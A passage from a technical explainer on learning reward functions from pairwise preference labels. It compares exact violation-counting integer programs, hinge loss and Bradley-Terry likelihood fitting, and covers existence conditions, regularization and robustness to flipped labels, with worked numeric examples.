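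A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, write one that minimizes the 0-1 loss of an ordinary classifier. It also works for comparisons once feature differences replace the features:

minimize z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ

subject to w·dᵢ ≥ δ − M zᵢ for every comparison i

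−B ≤ wⱼ ≤ B for every weight j

zᵢ = 0 or 1

Each of the m comparisons has a binary variable zᵢ. If zᵢ is 0, the score gap must be at least δ. If zᵢ is 1, the comparison counts as a violation, and the large constant M lowers the required gap so far that the constraint has no effect. The sum of the zᵢ is the number of violations.

The minimum gap δ must be positive. If it were zero, the program could set every weight to zero, which would tie every pair. Every constraint would then be 0 ≥ 0, and the program would count no violations even though the reward can't rank anything.

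The weights need a bound B because M has to cover the worst violation they can produce. Doubling all the weights doubles every gap, including the negative ones. Without a bound, some weights would push a contradicted gap below δ − M, and the program would exclude them even after counting the violation. With the bound, δ plus B times the sum of the absolute feature differences is large enough for M. A much larger M can let violations go uncounted, because solvers treat a value such as 0.000001 as zero. If M is a million, a violation of size 1 can be missed this way.

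δ also has to be small enough relative to B. If the weights can't exceed 0.5 and two answers differ only by 1 on a single feature, the gap can't exceed 0.5, so with δ = 1 the program counts a violation even when the order is right. Ustun and Rudin set the minimum gap to 0.1 when they can't calculate a proper value, and note that this assumes something about the size of the features. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2026) instead rules out all-zero weights by fixing the first weight at 1. This requires knowing that the first feature makes an option better.

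*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses similar constraints to enforce majority preferences instead of counting individual labels.

### Five comparisons solved by hand

Suppose chatbot answers have two features, the number of correct facts and a clarity rating, and people have compared five pairs of answers. For each pair, the table gives the preferred answer's features minus the other's, and the score gap under two sets of weights.

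| Comparison | Facts | Clarity | Gap with weights (1, 1) | Gap with weights (−⅓, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | −5 | 1 |

Comparison 5 looks like a slip, because the person chose an answer with four fewer correct facts that was also less clear.

Let δ be 1 and B be 5. The largest total difference is 5, in comparison 5, so M must be at least 1 + 5 × 5 = 26. Comparison 1 requires the weight on facts to be at least 1, and comparison 2 requires the same for clarity. If both weights are positive, comparison 5 has a negative gap, so any choice of weights violates at least one of these three comparisons. Weights of (1, 1) violate only comparison 5, so they are optimal, with four agreements out of five.

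This is easy with two weights. Only their direction affects the order, and each comparison splits the circle of directions in half, so five comparisons create at most ten sectors to check. With n comparisons and d weights, the number of regions grows roughly as n^(d−1), so checking them all soon becomes impractical as d increases.

To search more efficiently, solvers let the binary variables take fractional values, solve this easier problem, then fix one variable at 0 or 1 and repeat. They drop a branch if the easier problem shows that it can't beat the best solution found so far. A large M makes this slow, because a tiny fractional value of zᵢ is then enough to allow a violation, so the easier problem rules out few branches.

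Horowitz and Lee report that studies using integer programs for this kind of count are usually limited to about 1,000 observations and a few parameters. HelpSteer3 has about 40 times as many comparisons, and a neural reward model has millions or billions of weights. Gradient training, the usual method for neural networks, doesn't help either. A small change to the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

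The counting method's error also shrinks slowly as labels are added. Horowitz and Lee note that when the data determine the weights, the error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size. Halving it therefore takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for most statistical methods.

### From the count to the hinge loss

The easier problem that solvers use is also a fitting method in its own right. If zᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1, the program makes it as small as the constraint allows:

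zᵢ = max(0, δ − score gap) / M

Since M is the same for every comparison, minimizing the sum of the zᵢ means minimizing the sum of max(0, δ − score gap). Each term is the hinge loss, best known from support vector machines, a family of classifiers. It is zero when the gap is at least δ, and rises by one unit for every unit the gap falls below δ. This surrogate loss is convex, so a solver can minimize it quickly even with many comparisons.

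But the hinge loss grows with the size of a violation, while the count treats all violations alike. In the five comparisons, weights of (1, 1) have a hinge loss of 6, all of it from comparison 5. The hinge loss is smallest at weights of (−⅓, ⅓), where it is 4. These weights agree with only three labels instead of four, and they give correct facts a negative weight. Comparison 5, whose label is probably a mistake, reversed the sign of that weight because its two answers were so different. Without it, weights of (1, 1) would have a hinge loss of zero.

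The fractional solution also shows why the exact search is hard. Its objective is 4/26, or about 0.15 violations, while the true minimum is 1. Here a solver can round 0.15 up to 1 and stop, but with hundreds of violations, the gap between the fractional objective and the true minimum would leave much more to search.

The hinge loss doesn't always go wrong like this. Horowitz and Lee cite conditions under which minimizing a suitably weighted hinge loss classifies correctly, provided the model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited. A weighted sum of two features is much less flexible, and five labels are very little data. Ustun and Rudin recommend the exact 0-1 loss, and would switch to a convex loss only when the exact problem is too hard to solve or the user needs probabilities.

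### Robot paths and Formula 1 races

In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) applied exact counting to a more complicated reward. A designer first writes the task as a formula in temporal logic, a language for rules about what must happen and when. The formula gives every robot path a number that is positive if the path obeys the rules and negative if it breaks them. A larger number means the path obeys the rules by a wider margin. Weights on the parts of the formula represent what a person cares about, and the researchers choose the weights that correctly order as many comparisons as possible.

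The weights are always positive, so they can't change the sign of a path's score. A safe path therefore scores higher than an unsafe one, even if people labeled the unsafe path as better in every comparison. This protects the reward against one kind of wrong label, as long as the designer wrote the safety rules correctly.

The formula takes the minimum of its parts for "and" and the maximum for "or". Because these operations are nested, weights multiply, which a linear program can't handle. The researchers take logarithms to turn the products into sums. Logarithms only work for positive numbers, so the researchers first remove the parts of the formula whose sign differs from the final score's, since those parts can't affect it. They show that neither step changes which weights are best. The result is a mixed-integer linear program.

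In the robot test, a robot had to visit one of two regions, continue to a third and avoid an unsafe area. The researchers generated ten paths from random weights, paired them into five comparisons and fitted the weights. When they reversed one of the five labels and fitted again, the new weights produced a different path. They count this as sensitivity to small changes in preference. But if the reversed label were a mistake, the same result would mean that one wrong label had changed the robot's behavior. With only five comparisons, many weights probably satisfy them all, so the solver's choice among those weights could also explain part of the change.

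The larger test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops, distance to the car ahead and whether the car finished the race. The researchers turned the finishing orders from 2021, 2022 and 2024 into comparisons between cars, then tested the fitted weights on the 2025 race. They left out the 2023 race because a false start had shortened it. The solver started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and had four hours to improve on it, so it may not have found the best possible count. The baseline was a random search that kept the best of 1,000 sets of weights, and the search was repeated 1,000 times. A revised version of the paper changed the results, so the table gives both versions. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in the 2025 race that the weights ordered correctly.

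| Version and cars included | Random search, mean ± standard deviation | Integer program |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, without retirements | 84.8 ± 1.3 | 84.97 |
| November 2025, with retirements | 76.6 ± 9.7 | 81.05 |
| Revised, without retirements | 82.5 ± 2.6 | 81.7 |
| Revised, with retirements | 78.8 ± 10.4 | 85.3 |

Without retirements, the two methods are nearly equal. Eighteen finishers make 153 pairs, so the integer program's 84.97 percent is 130 pairs, while the random search averaged 129.7. In the revised version, the random search is slightly ahead. With retirements, the integer program leads by 4 to 7 points, but this lead is less than one standard deviation of the random search's results and comes from a single race. The integer program also started from ten times as many random samples as each run of the baseline, which could explain some of its lead.

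The revised version also tested a shorter formula, which ordered 90.2 percent of the training pairs correctly but only 64.7 percent of the test pairs. A formula can therefore agree with most of the labels used to fit it and still predict new ones poorly.

Karagulle and colleagues didn't compare their method with a likelihood fit. A Bradley-Terry fit of the same formula might have predicted the 2025 race as well or better. They describe the racing test as a proof of concept, and it shows that exact counting can work with a fairly complicated reward on a few hundred comparisons.

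### When many rewards have the same count

Many different rewards usually tie for the best count. In the five comparisons, weights of (1, 1) and (3, 5) both agree with the first four labels and contradict the fifth. But if one answer in a new pair has three more correct facts and is two points less clear, weights of (1, 1) score it higher by 1 and weights of (3, 5) score it lower by 1. Because both sets of weights have the same count, the prediction depends on which set the solver happens to find.

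Orders of a fixed list have the same problem. *On Minimum Violations Ranking in Paired Comparisons* shows that two unbeaten items can swap places at the top without adding a violation, and that an unbeaten item doesn't have to be at the top. *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (Akbari, Escobedo and Sefair, 2026) gives an example with two cycles. Item 1 beats 2, 2 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, while 2 and 3 each beat the other once. If those five results are all the data, every order has at least two violations, and 12 of the 24 orders have exactly two. Two of those 12, 3-1-2-4 and 2-4-1-3, disagree on five of the six pairs.

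*On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) measures this with the optimal diameter, the largest number of pairs on which two optimal orders disagree. In the example above it is 5. A small diameter means the choice of optimal order hardly matters. *Rankability and Linear Ordering Problem* (2022) gives an algorithm that lists every optimal order, but it works through subsets of the items, and the number of subsets doubles with each item added. Akbari and colleagues object that standard methods force a strict order on items that are actually tied, and they propose a version of the problem that allows ties.

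When several sets of weights tie for the fewest violations, a second criterion can choose among them. Ustun and Rudin add a penalty on the size of the weights, small enough that it can never outweigh a violation. In the five comparisons, a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the absolute weights is at most 0.5, and it picks (1, 1) among the weights with one violation. Another criterion is to maximize the smallest score gap among the satisfied comparisons while keeping the weights bounded, which also gives equal weights here. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (2016) takes a similar approach. The two criteria can disagree on other data, and both depend on the units of the features. If the clarity rating ran to 100 instead of 10, the same penalty could select a different balance between facts and clarity.

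Without such a criterion, the solver may stop at a poor solution. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, trained a classifier on data that a straight line could separate perfectly. Infinitely many lines had zero loss, and the search stopped at the first one it found, which lay very close to one of the classes. They ran the search many times from different random starting points and took a majority vote of the results. With comparisons, one can similarly fit several rewards and use the majority prediction for each new pair. If the rewards disagree on a pair, the prediction for that pair depends on the solver.

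Horowitz and Lee go further and calculate the whole range of scores that the data allow. Their method needs several observations for each combination of features to estimate which answer is more common. It then uses two linear programs to find the lowest and highest score a new case can have under any weights that match those majorities. If both scores are positive or both are negative, all of these weights give the same prediction. If the range includes zero, the method leaves the case unclassified or decides at random. The same calculation works for the five comparisons if we treat the first four as correct. For the new pair with three more facts and two points less clarity, the score gap can be anything from −1 to 9, so the labels don't determine which answer people would prefer.

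## Fitting a choice model by likelihood

Finding the scores that agree with the most labels is hard, partly because a small change to the scores usually leaves the number of agreements unchanged. The Bradley-Terry loss changes smoothly with every score, so a computer can improve the scores in small steps from any starting point. This is faster, but the resulting order may agree with fewer labels than another order would.

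### How each comparison moves the scores

One comparison adds ln(1 + exp(−score gap)) to the loss. As the gap rises, this loss falls at the rate

1 / (1 + exp(score gap))

which is the probability the model gives to the opposite label. Each comparison therefore pulls the preferred option's score up and the other option's score down, with a force equal to that probability. At a score gap of 5 the force is 0.007, at zero it is 0.5 and at −5 it is 0.993. The more a label contradicts the scores, the harder it pulls, but the force never exceeds 1.

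Each win pulls a response's score up by one minus the probability the model gave to that win, and each loss pulls it down by the probability the model gave to a win. If all scores start at zero, these probabilities are all 0.5, so each of the 30 comparisons pulls by 0.5. A has 12 wins and 8 losses, for a net upward pull of 2. B's net pull is 4 upward, and C's is 6 downward. The pulls change as the scores move, and the fit is finished when they cancel for every response. This happens when each response's actual number of wins equals its expected number, the condition that gave the scores of 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

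*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a simple way to solve these equations, published by the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. in 1957. The method uses strengths, the exponentials of the scores. In each round, an option's new strength is its number of wins divided by the sum, over its comparisons, of 1 / (its strength + its opponent's strength). The method is slow but reliable. If the three responses start with equal strengths, B's strength relative to A's rises from 1 to 1.17, 1.25 and 1.30 as it approaches 1.36.

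### Why the order follows total wins

If people compared every pair of options equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by total wins. To see why, suppose option i has a higher fitted score than option k. The model then gives i a better chance than k of beating any third option, and a better than even chance of beating k. Since every pair was compared equally often, i has more expected wins than k. Expected wins equal actual wins at the maximum of the likelihood, so i also has more actual wins.

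This no longer holds when the numbers of comparisons are unequal. Suppose A beat B by 6 to 4, B beat C by 90 to 10, and nobody compared A with C. B has 94 wins and A has 6, but Bradley-Terry ranks A first because it can match both results exactly by placing A 0.41 above B and B 2.20 above C.

### Linear and neural rewards

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the score gap is w·dᵢ, as in the mixed-integer program. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences, an idea they trace to 1973. Each comparison's loss is convex in the gap, and the gap is linear in the weights, so the summed loss is convex in the weights. The search therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and standard software easily handles tens of thousands of comparisons.

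With features, however, each comparison's pull on a weight is multiplied by the difference in that feature. In comparison 5 of the five from the last section, the person chose an answer with four fewer correct facts, probably by mistake. When both weights are zero, the total pull on the facts weight is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 2 − 1 − 4) = −1. The Bradley-Terry fit gives weights of about −0.19 on facts and 0.30 on clarity. Like the hinge loss, it agrees with three labels instead of four and penalizes correct facts.

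In the usual neural version, which Lambert describes, developers add a small linear layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of the last token into a single score. They score both answers, calculate the Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the whole network to reduce it. The loss is still convex in the scores but not in the network's weights, so different runs can end with different rewards. Lambert also warns that maximizing the average probability of the labels isn't the same as maximizing their average log-probability. Averaging plain probabilities gives a bounded loss, one of the symmetric losses that people use to limit the effect of wrong labels.

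### When the scores run to infinity

If A beat B in their only comparison, the likelihood has no maximum, because a larger score gap always makes the label more probable. The same happens whenever some reward satisfies every comparison, because doubling its scores makes every label more probable. Without comparison 5, for example, weights of (1, 1) satisfy the other four comparisons, (10, 10) fit them better, and (100, 100) better still. So perfectly consistent labels, the easiest case for counting, have no maximum-likelihood fit.

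Scores can run to infinity even when the labels conflict. Ford showed that the maximum exists unless the options can be split into two groups so that nothing in one group ever beat anything in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this with a graph that has an arrow from each winner to each option it beat. Once we fix one score or the average, there is a unique maximum exactly when the graph is strongly connected, so that we can follow arrows from any option to any other.

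The three responses pass this test. C never beat B, but C beat A four times and A beat B six times, so there is a path from C to B. This is why the fit gives B only an 82 percent chance of beating C, even though B won all ten of their comparisons. If A had also beaten C ten times out of ten, no arrow would leave C, and C's score would diverge to minus infinity.

Fitting by likelihood requires a chain of comparisons that links all the options, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that the results must also run in both directions. Without such a chain, no amount of data can rank options in one group against those in another. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains that this is because we can double every strength in one group without changing the likelihood.

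Before fitting, an analyst can use a standard algorithm to check, for every pair of options, whether a path of wins leads from one to the other. This takes time proportional to the cube of the number of options. If paths run both ways, the fitted probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only one way, the option at its start has a fitted probability of exactly 1 of winning. If there is no path, the data allow any probability. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* recommends removing the comparisons whose fitted probability is 0 or 1 and fitting the rest. It adds that infinite scores are the usual reason an iterative fit reaches its iteration limit without converging.

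More labels per pair make the problem less likely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) proves that the maximum exists with probability at least

1 − n(n − 1) × (κ / (1 + κ))^L

for n options, where κ is the strongest option's strength divided by the weakest's and L is the smallest number of labels on any compared pair. For ten options whose scores span 3 points, guaranteeing a 95 percent chance takes 155 labels per pair. Far fewer are usually enough, because the bound requires both options in every pair to win at least once, while the maximum only needs paths.

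Comparisons of AI answers are far sparser than this. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, which used over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per chatbot on average. Reward models typically learn from about half as many comparisons as there are answers, so each answer wins or loses its only comparison, and separate scores for the answers would all be infinite. A reward calculated from features avoids this by sharing its weights across answers. However, a large neural network may still match every training label, and its score gaps then keep growing as long as training continues. According to Lambert, developers usually train on each comparison only once to avoid overfitting, which also limits this growth.

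### Adding a penalty

The standard repair is to add a penalty on large scores to the loss:

(λ/2) × (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the scores with mean zero and variance 1/λ. It pulls each score toward zero with a force of λ times the score. Each comparison pulls with a force of at most 1, so the fitted score of an option with m comparisons must lie between −m/λ and m/λ. A finite maximum therefore always exists, and it is unique.

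With λ = 1, if option A beats option B in their only comparison, the penalized score gap is 0.67, which gives A an estimated 66 percent chance of winning the next one. After ten wins out of ten, A's estimated chance is 89 percent, and after a hundred out of a hundred it is 98 percent. Without the penalty, it would be 100 percent in all three cases. With the same penalty on the weights, fitting the four consistent comparisons gives facts and clarity equal weights of 0.67.

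If people compared every pair equally often, the penalty doesn't change the order. Each item's actual wins must equal its expected wins plus a pull toward zero, and both terms increase with the score, so items with more wins still score higher. The penalty also produces scores when nobody compared one group of items with another, by making each group's average score zero. But the ranking across groups then depends entirely on the assumption that the groups are equally good on average. Held-out comparisons can help choose λ, but they can't test that assumption unless some of them link the groups.

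### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Suppose people prefer i to j with probability p, and the model says q. The average loss per label is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is lowest when q equals p, and the excess over that minimum is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The minimum doesn't depend on the scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use this to show that fitting Bradley-Terry to unlimited data gives the member of the model family with the smallest average divergence from people's true choice probabilities, where each pair counts in proportion to how often people compared it.

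For the three responses, the divergences are 0.06 for A and B, 0.08 for A and C, and 0.19 for B and C. Multiplying each by its ten labels and adding the results gives about 3.3, which is the difference in log-likelihood between Bradley-Terry and the free probabilities in the earlier test. The pair B and C contributes the most because people always chose B, while the model gives C an 18 percent chance. Placing B lower would increase that pair's divergence.

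Because of this weighting, how often people compare each pair can change the fitted order. Suppose people compared A with B more often, still preferring A 60 percent of the time, and the other two pairs kept their ten labels. At 20 comparisons of A with B, the fit ties them. At 30, it puts A first. Counting would choose A, B, C in every case, because this order matches the majority on all three pairs. If the majorities formed a cycle, the number of labels per pair would matter for counting too.

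Pukdee and colleagues tested the result in a simulation with 16 items. They built two sets of choice probabilities with the same closest Bradley-Terry scores, but only the first set followed Bradley-Terry exactly. Then they trained small neural networks on 128 to 131,072 comparisons from each set. With the most data, the typical error in the scores was 0.10 for the first set and 0.07 for the second, down from about 0.25 for both. But the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More data brought the fit closer to the best Bradley-Terry scores, but couldn't remove the error caused by using Bradley-Terry for choices that didn't follow it.

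They also studied how the choice of pairs affects predictions on real data. They trained linear rewards on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, using features from a Llama language model, and tested them all on UltraFeedback comparisons that another reward model had relabeled. They calculated each dataset's connectivity, which is low if two rewards can differ on the test answers while giving nearly the same gaps on the training pairs.

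| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

UltraFeedback covers general requests, while HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many safety questions, so training a reward on either of those two covers fewer of the differences that matter in the test. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences. The software check described earlier flagged 48 percent of SHP's labels as likely errors, yet a reward trained on 10,000 SHP comparisons was right 78 percent of the time. That would be very unlikely if random flips had reversed 48 percent of the labels.

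### When Bradley-Terry is exact

Bradley-Terry holds exactly if we can give every option a positive number so that the odds of preferring i to j are i's number divided by j's. Pukdee and colleagues describe a way of collecting data that guarantees this, in which, for each prompt, the preferred answer is drawn from one distribution and the rejected answer independently from another.

Suppose a good writer produces answer i 30 percent of the time and answer j 20 percent of the time, while a poor writer produces them 10 and 20 percent of the time. The dataset pairs one answer from each writer and always labels the good writer's answer as preferred. Answer i is preferred to j in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent of the pairs, and j to i in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent, so the odds are 3 to 1. In general, an option's score is

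ln(probability among preferred answers / probability among rejected answers)

which is ln 3 = 1.10 for i and 0 for j. The scores are exact, but they measure which writer an answer probably came from. If the good writer also happens to use more bullet points, bullet points will earn reward.

Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry may be wrong for datasets in which someone edits a bad answer to make a good one, because the two answers then depend on each other. That dependence is a reason to doubt the model but doesn't disprove it. They prove that if Bradley-Terry holds, some independent process would produce the same choice probabilities, but the actual data needn't come from one. If the edited pairs form no loops, Bradley-Terry can still fit them perfectly with a separate score for each answer.

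### When a likelihood fit also gets the most agreements

Suppose people prefer i in a given pair with probability p, and we can choose the pair's score gap freely. At a gap of zero, the average Bradley-Terry loss changes at a rate of (1 − 2p)/2 as the gap in favor of i grows. If p is above one half, this rate is negative, so the best gap is positive and the reward agrees with the majority. A loss that always gets the sign right is called classification-calibrated. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, cites Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's general result that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. The hinge loss also meets this condition.

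With unlimited data and a reward gap that can be set separately for every pair, the Bradley-Terry fit agrees with as many labels as possible. Real rewards are more restricted, so this guarantee can fail badly. Suppose chatbot answers come in three lengths: 100, 200 and 1,200 words. Three quarters of the comparisons are between 100 and 200 words, and the rest are between 200 and 1,200. People prefer the 200-word answer 70 percent of the time in both cases. The reward is a single weight w times the length in hundreds of words.

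- If w is positive, the reward agrees with 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 percent of the labels.
- If w is negative, it agrees with 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40 percent.

Counting therefore picks a positive weight. Under Bradley-Terry, the average gradient of the log-likelihood per label at w = 0 is 0.5 × (0.75 × 1 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 10 × 0.4) = −0.35. It is negative because the long answers differ by ten units instead of one. The best weight is about −0.056, so the fitted reward agrees with only 40 percent of the labels, which is worse than chance, and collecting more labels won't fix this. But if each length has its own score, both methods give 200 words the highest score and agree with 70 percent of the labels.

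Giving every option its own score still restricts the model when the compared pairs form loops, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) gives a general reason why no convex loss can be expected to overcome this. Finding the order with the fewest violated comparisons is NP-hard, and a convex loss that always led to that order would usually let a computer find it quickly.

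Duchi and colleagues also prove that convex losses on the score gap can fail even when the best order is easy to see. Their low-noise condition is stated in terms of net leads, where an option's net lead over another is its wins minus its losses against it. If A leads B and B leads C, then A's net lead over C must be at least the sum of the other two. Suppose A beats B by 6 to 4, B beats C by 10 to 0, and A beats C by 510 to 490. The net leads are 2, 10 and 20, so the condition holds, and A, B, C is clearly the order with the fewest violations. But the thousand comparisons between A and C keep their scores nearly equal, and B won 14 of its 20 comparisons with them, so Bradley-Terry scores B about 0.82 above A. Duchi and colleagues propose combining many people's partial preferences into a fuller ranking or set of scores before fitting, instead of applying the loss to each comparison.

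Bradley-Terry can also get the order right when its curve is wrong. If people compare every pair equally often and their choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a higher-ranked option has more expected wins than a lower-ranked one, so with enough labels the fit ranks them correctly. The three responses violate strong stochastic transitivity because A ranks above B but beats C only 60 percent of the time, while B beats C every time.

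### A classifier in place of Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues argue that many uses of a reward don't need accurate probabilities. A reward used to pick the best of several answers only has to rank them correctly, a property they call order consistency. They propose splitting every comparison into two examples, one answer labeled as a winner and the other as a loser. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict from an answer alone whether it won, and the classifier's estimate of the answer's log-odds of winning becomes the reward.

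This is simpler than Bradley-Terry and works with any classification software, but it ignores which opponent each option faced. If A beat B by 6 to 4 and B beat C by 90 to 10, a classifier with a free score for each option ranks B first, because B won 85 percent of its comparisons and A won 60 percent. For the three responses, it gives the order B, A, C, as Bradley-Terry does. So aiming for order consistency doesn't guarantee the order with the most agreements. The problem should be smaller when opponents are drawn at random, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

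Those experiments included more than 12,000 runs, with six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets from Anthropic. An existing reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers added errors to between 5 and 38 percent of them. They used each fitted reward to pick the best of 500 answers, then scored that answer with the model that had supplied the labels. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifier's performance dropped less. The classifier also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, in tests with a fixed and fairly noisy labeler.

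The simulated errors followed a logistic curve, as Bradley-Terry assumes, so a wrong link function can't explain why the classifier did better on noisy labels. The classifier may have been easier to train or less prone to overfitting. The 10 percent threshold may not carry over to current systems, because the language models date from 2024 and the researchers trained small reward models on fixed features instead of fine-tuning whole language models. They also didn't test direct counting.

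In the same study, comparing answers to different prompts produced better rewards than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when answers to the same prompt were of similar quality. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, so the simulated labeler made fewer mistakes. Comparing a poem with a tax explanation may be harder for people than for a reward model.

### Leaving the link function unknown

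Kallus keeps the assumption that choices depend on the difference in reward, but estimates the curve from the data. The methods train a language model directly, without a separate reward model, and build on direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO defines an answer's reward as the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, and fits that reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. The same ideas can be used to fit an ordinary reward.

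One method alternates between fitting the curve and improving the reward. With the reward fixed, it puts the answers in each pair in random order, sorts the pairs by the difference in score, and finds the rising curve that makes the labels most probable. It does this by averaging neighboring pairs wherever the first answer's share of wins falls as the difference grows, until the curve no longer falls. It then holds the curve fixed and improves the reward. Another method produces a smoother curve by estimating the chance that the first answer wins at each difference from the labels of pairs with similar differences, leaving out the pair it is predicting.

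Kallus's third method compares pairs with other pairs. For two comparisons with score gaps g₁ and g₂, its practical version uses the loss ln(1 + exp(−(g₁ + g₂))), so a large positive gap in one comparison can offset a small negative gap in the other. Counting uses only whether each gap is above zero, while this method also uses their relative sizes. It can therefore learn more from each label if the same curve applies to all pairs, an assumption that counting doesn't require.

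In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run, Kallus started from a logistic curve and gradually made it flatter in the middle. At the most extreme setting, people were almost guessing at a difference of 0.5 and almost certain at 2.5. All the methods did well with the logistic curve. As the curve changed, DPO got worse and the smoother method did best throughout. The method that alternates between curve and reward was less accurate but hardly affected by the change. Small changes had little effect on the pairs-of-pairs method, but it got worse with large ones because it still uses a logistic loss.

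A test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model and 5,000 prompts gave a similar pattern, except that the pairs-of-pairs method was the most stable of the three. Kallus ran it only four times and describes the results as qualitative. A reward model supplied the true rewards, so the test shows that the methods can work when the assumed curve is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the curve is wrong for human choices.

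Allowing an unknown link also doesn't fix every failure of Bradley-Terry. Every link function implies strong stochastic transitivity, so if the labels on the three responses reflect people's true preferences, no link function can match them with one score per response.

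## Protecting the fit against wrong labels

A better link function doesn't help when someone clicks the wrong button. How much damage such a label does depends on the loss.

### What one wrong label costs

Suppose a reward orders a pair correctly with a score gap of g, and someone then reverses the label. The agreement count falls by one, whatever g is. The Bradley-Terry loss rises from ln(1 + exp(−g)) to ln(1 + exp(g)), an increase of exactly g. A reversed label therefore adds 0.1 to the loss on a close pair with a gap of 0.1, and 5 on an obvious pair with a gap of 5. This is how comparison 5, in the earlier example with facts and clarity, gave correct facts a negative weight.

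If every label has the same flip rate q, the expected Bradley-Terry loss of a comparison is

(1 − q) ln(1 + exp(−g)) + q ln(1 + exp(g)) = ln(1 + exp(−g)) + q × g

where g is now the gap measured against the correct label. Random flips therefore act like a tax of q on every unit of score gap. Shrinking all the gaps in proportion reduces the tax without changing the order. But a reward with only a few weights may be unable to shrink its largest gaps without misordering other pairs.

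### What uniform flips do to the fitted gaps

If people truly prefer one option with probability p, the labels favor it with probability

(1 − q) × p + q × (1 − p) = q + (1 − 2q) × p

At a flip rate of 20 percent, a true 90 percent preference appears as 74 percent, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The table shows the effect on other preferences when the fit can set each gap freely.

| True preference | True gap | Preference in the labels | Fitted gap | Share of the gap that remains |
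|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56.0% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65.0% | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74.0% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 29% |

Flipped labels don't change the sign of the gap as long as the flip rate q is below one half, because they only move the preference closer to 50 percent. They also don't change the order when each response has its own score and people compare every pair equally often, because Bradley-Terry then ranks responses by total wins and flips change all the expected totals by the same formula. With 20 percent flips, the expected wins of the three responses go from 12, 14 and 4 to 11.2, 12.4 and 6.4.

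But flips shrink large score gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so the gaps no longer add up along a chain of comparisons. Labels that followed Bradley-Terry perfectly before the flips don't follow it afterwards. Suppose people prefer A to C 98 percent of the time, B to D 90 percent of the time and D to C 80 percent of the time, and nobody compares the other pairs. A's true score is 3.89 above C's and B's is 3.58 above C's, so A is best. After 20 percent of the labels are flipped, the fit puts A 1.31 above C and B 1.80 above C. This reverses the order of A and B, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it. Counting agreements can't show whether A or B is better either, since both orders agree with the same labels.

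### The worst case for convex losses

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) shows how badly a restricted model can fail. The paper studies boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, but its proof also covers minimizing the loss directly. The proof applies to every smooth convex loss that decreases toward zero as the gap grows, including the logistic loss.

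The construction has only two features and four examples, two of which are identical. If its numbers are rescaled to whole numbers, the examples could represent four comparisons of chatbot answers. For each comparison, the table lists the preferred answer's features minus the other answer's, and the gap in reward between the two answers under two sets of weights.

| Comparison | Facts | Clarity | Gap with weights (0.084, 0) | Gap with weights (0.082, 0.130) |
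|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
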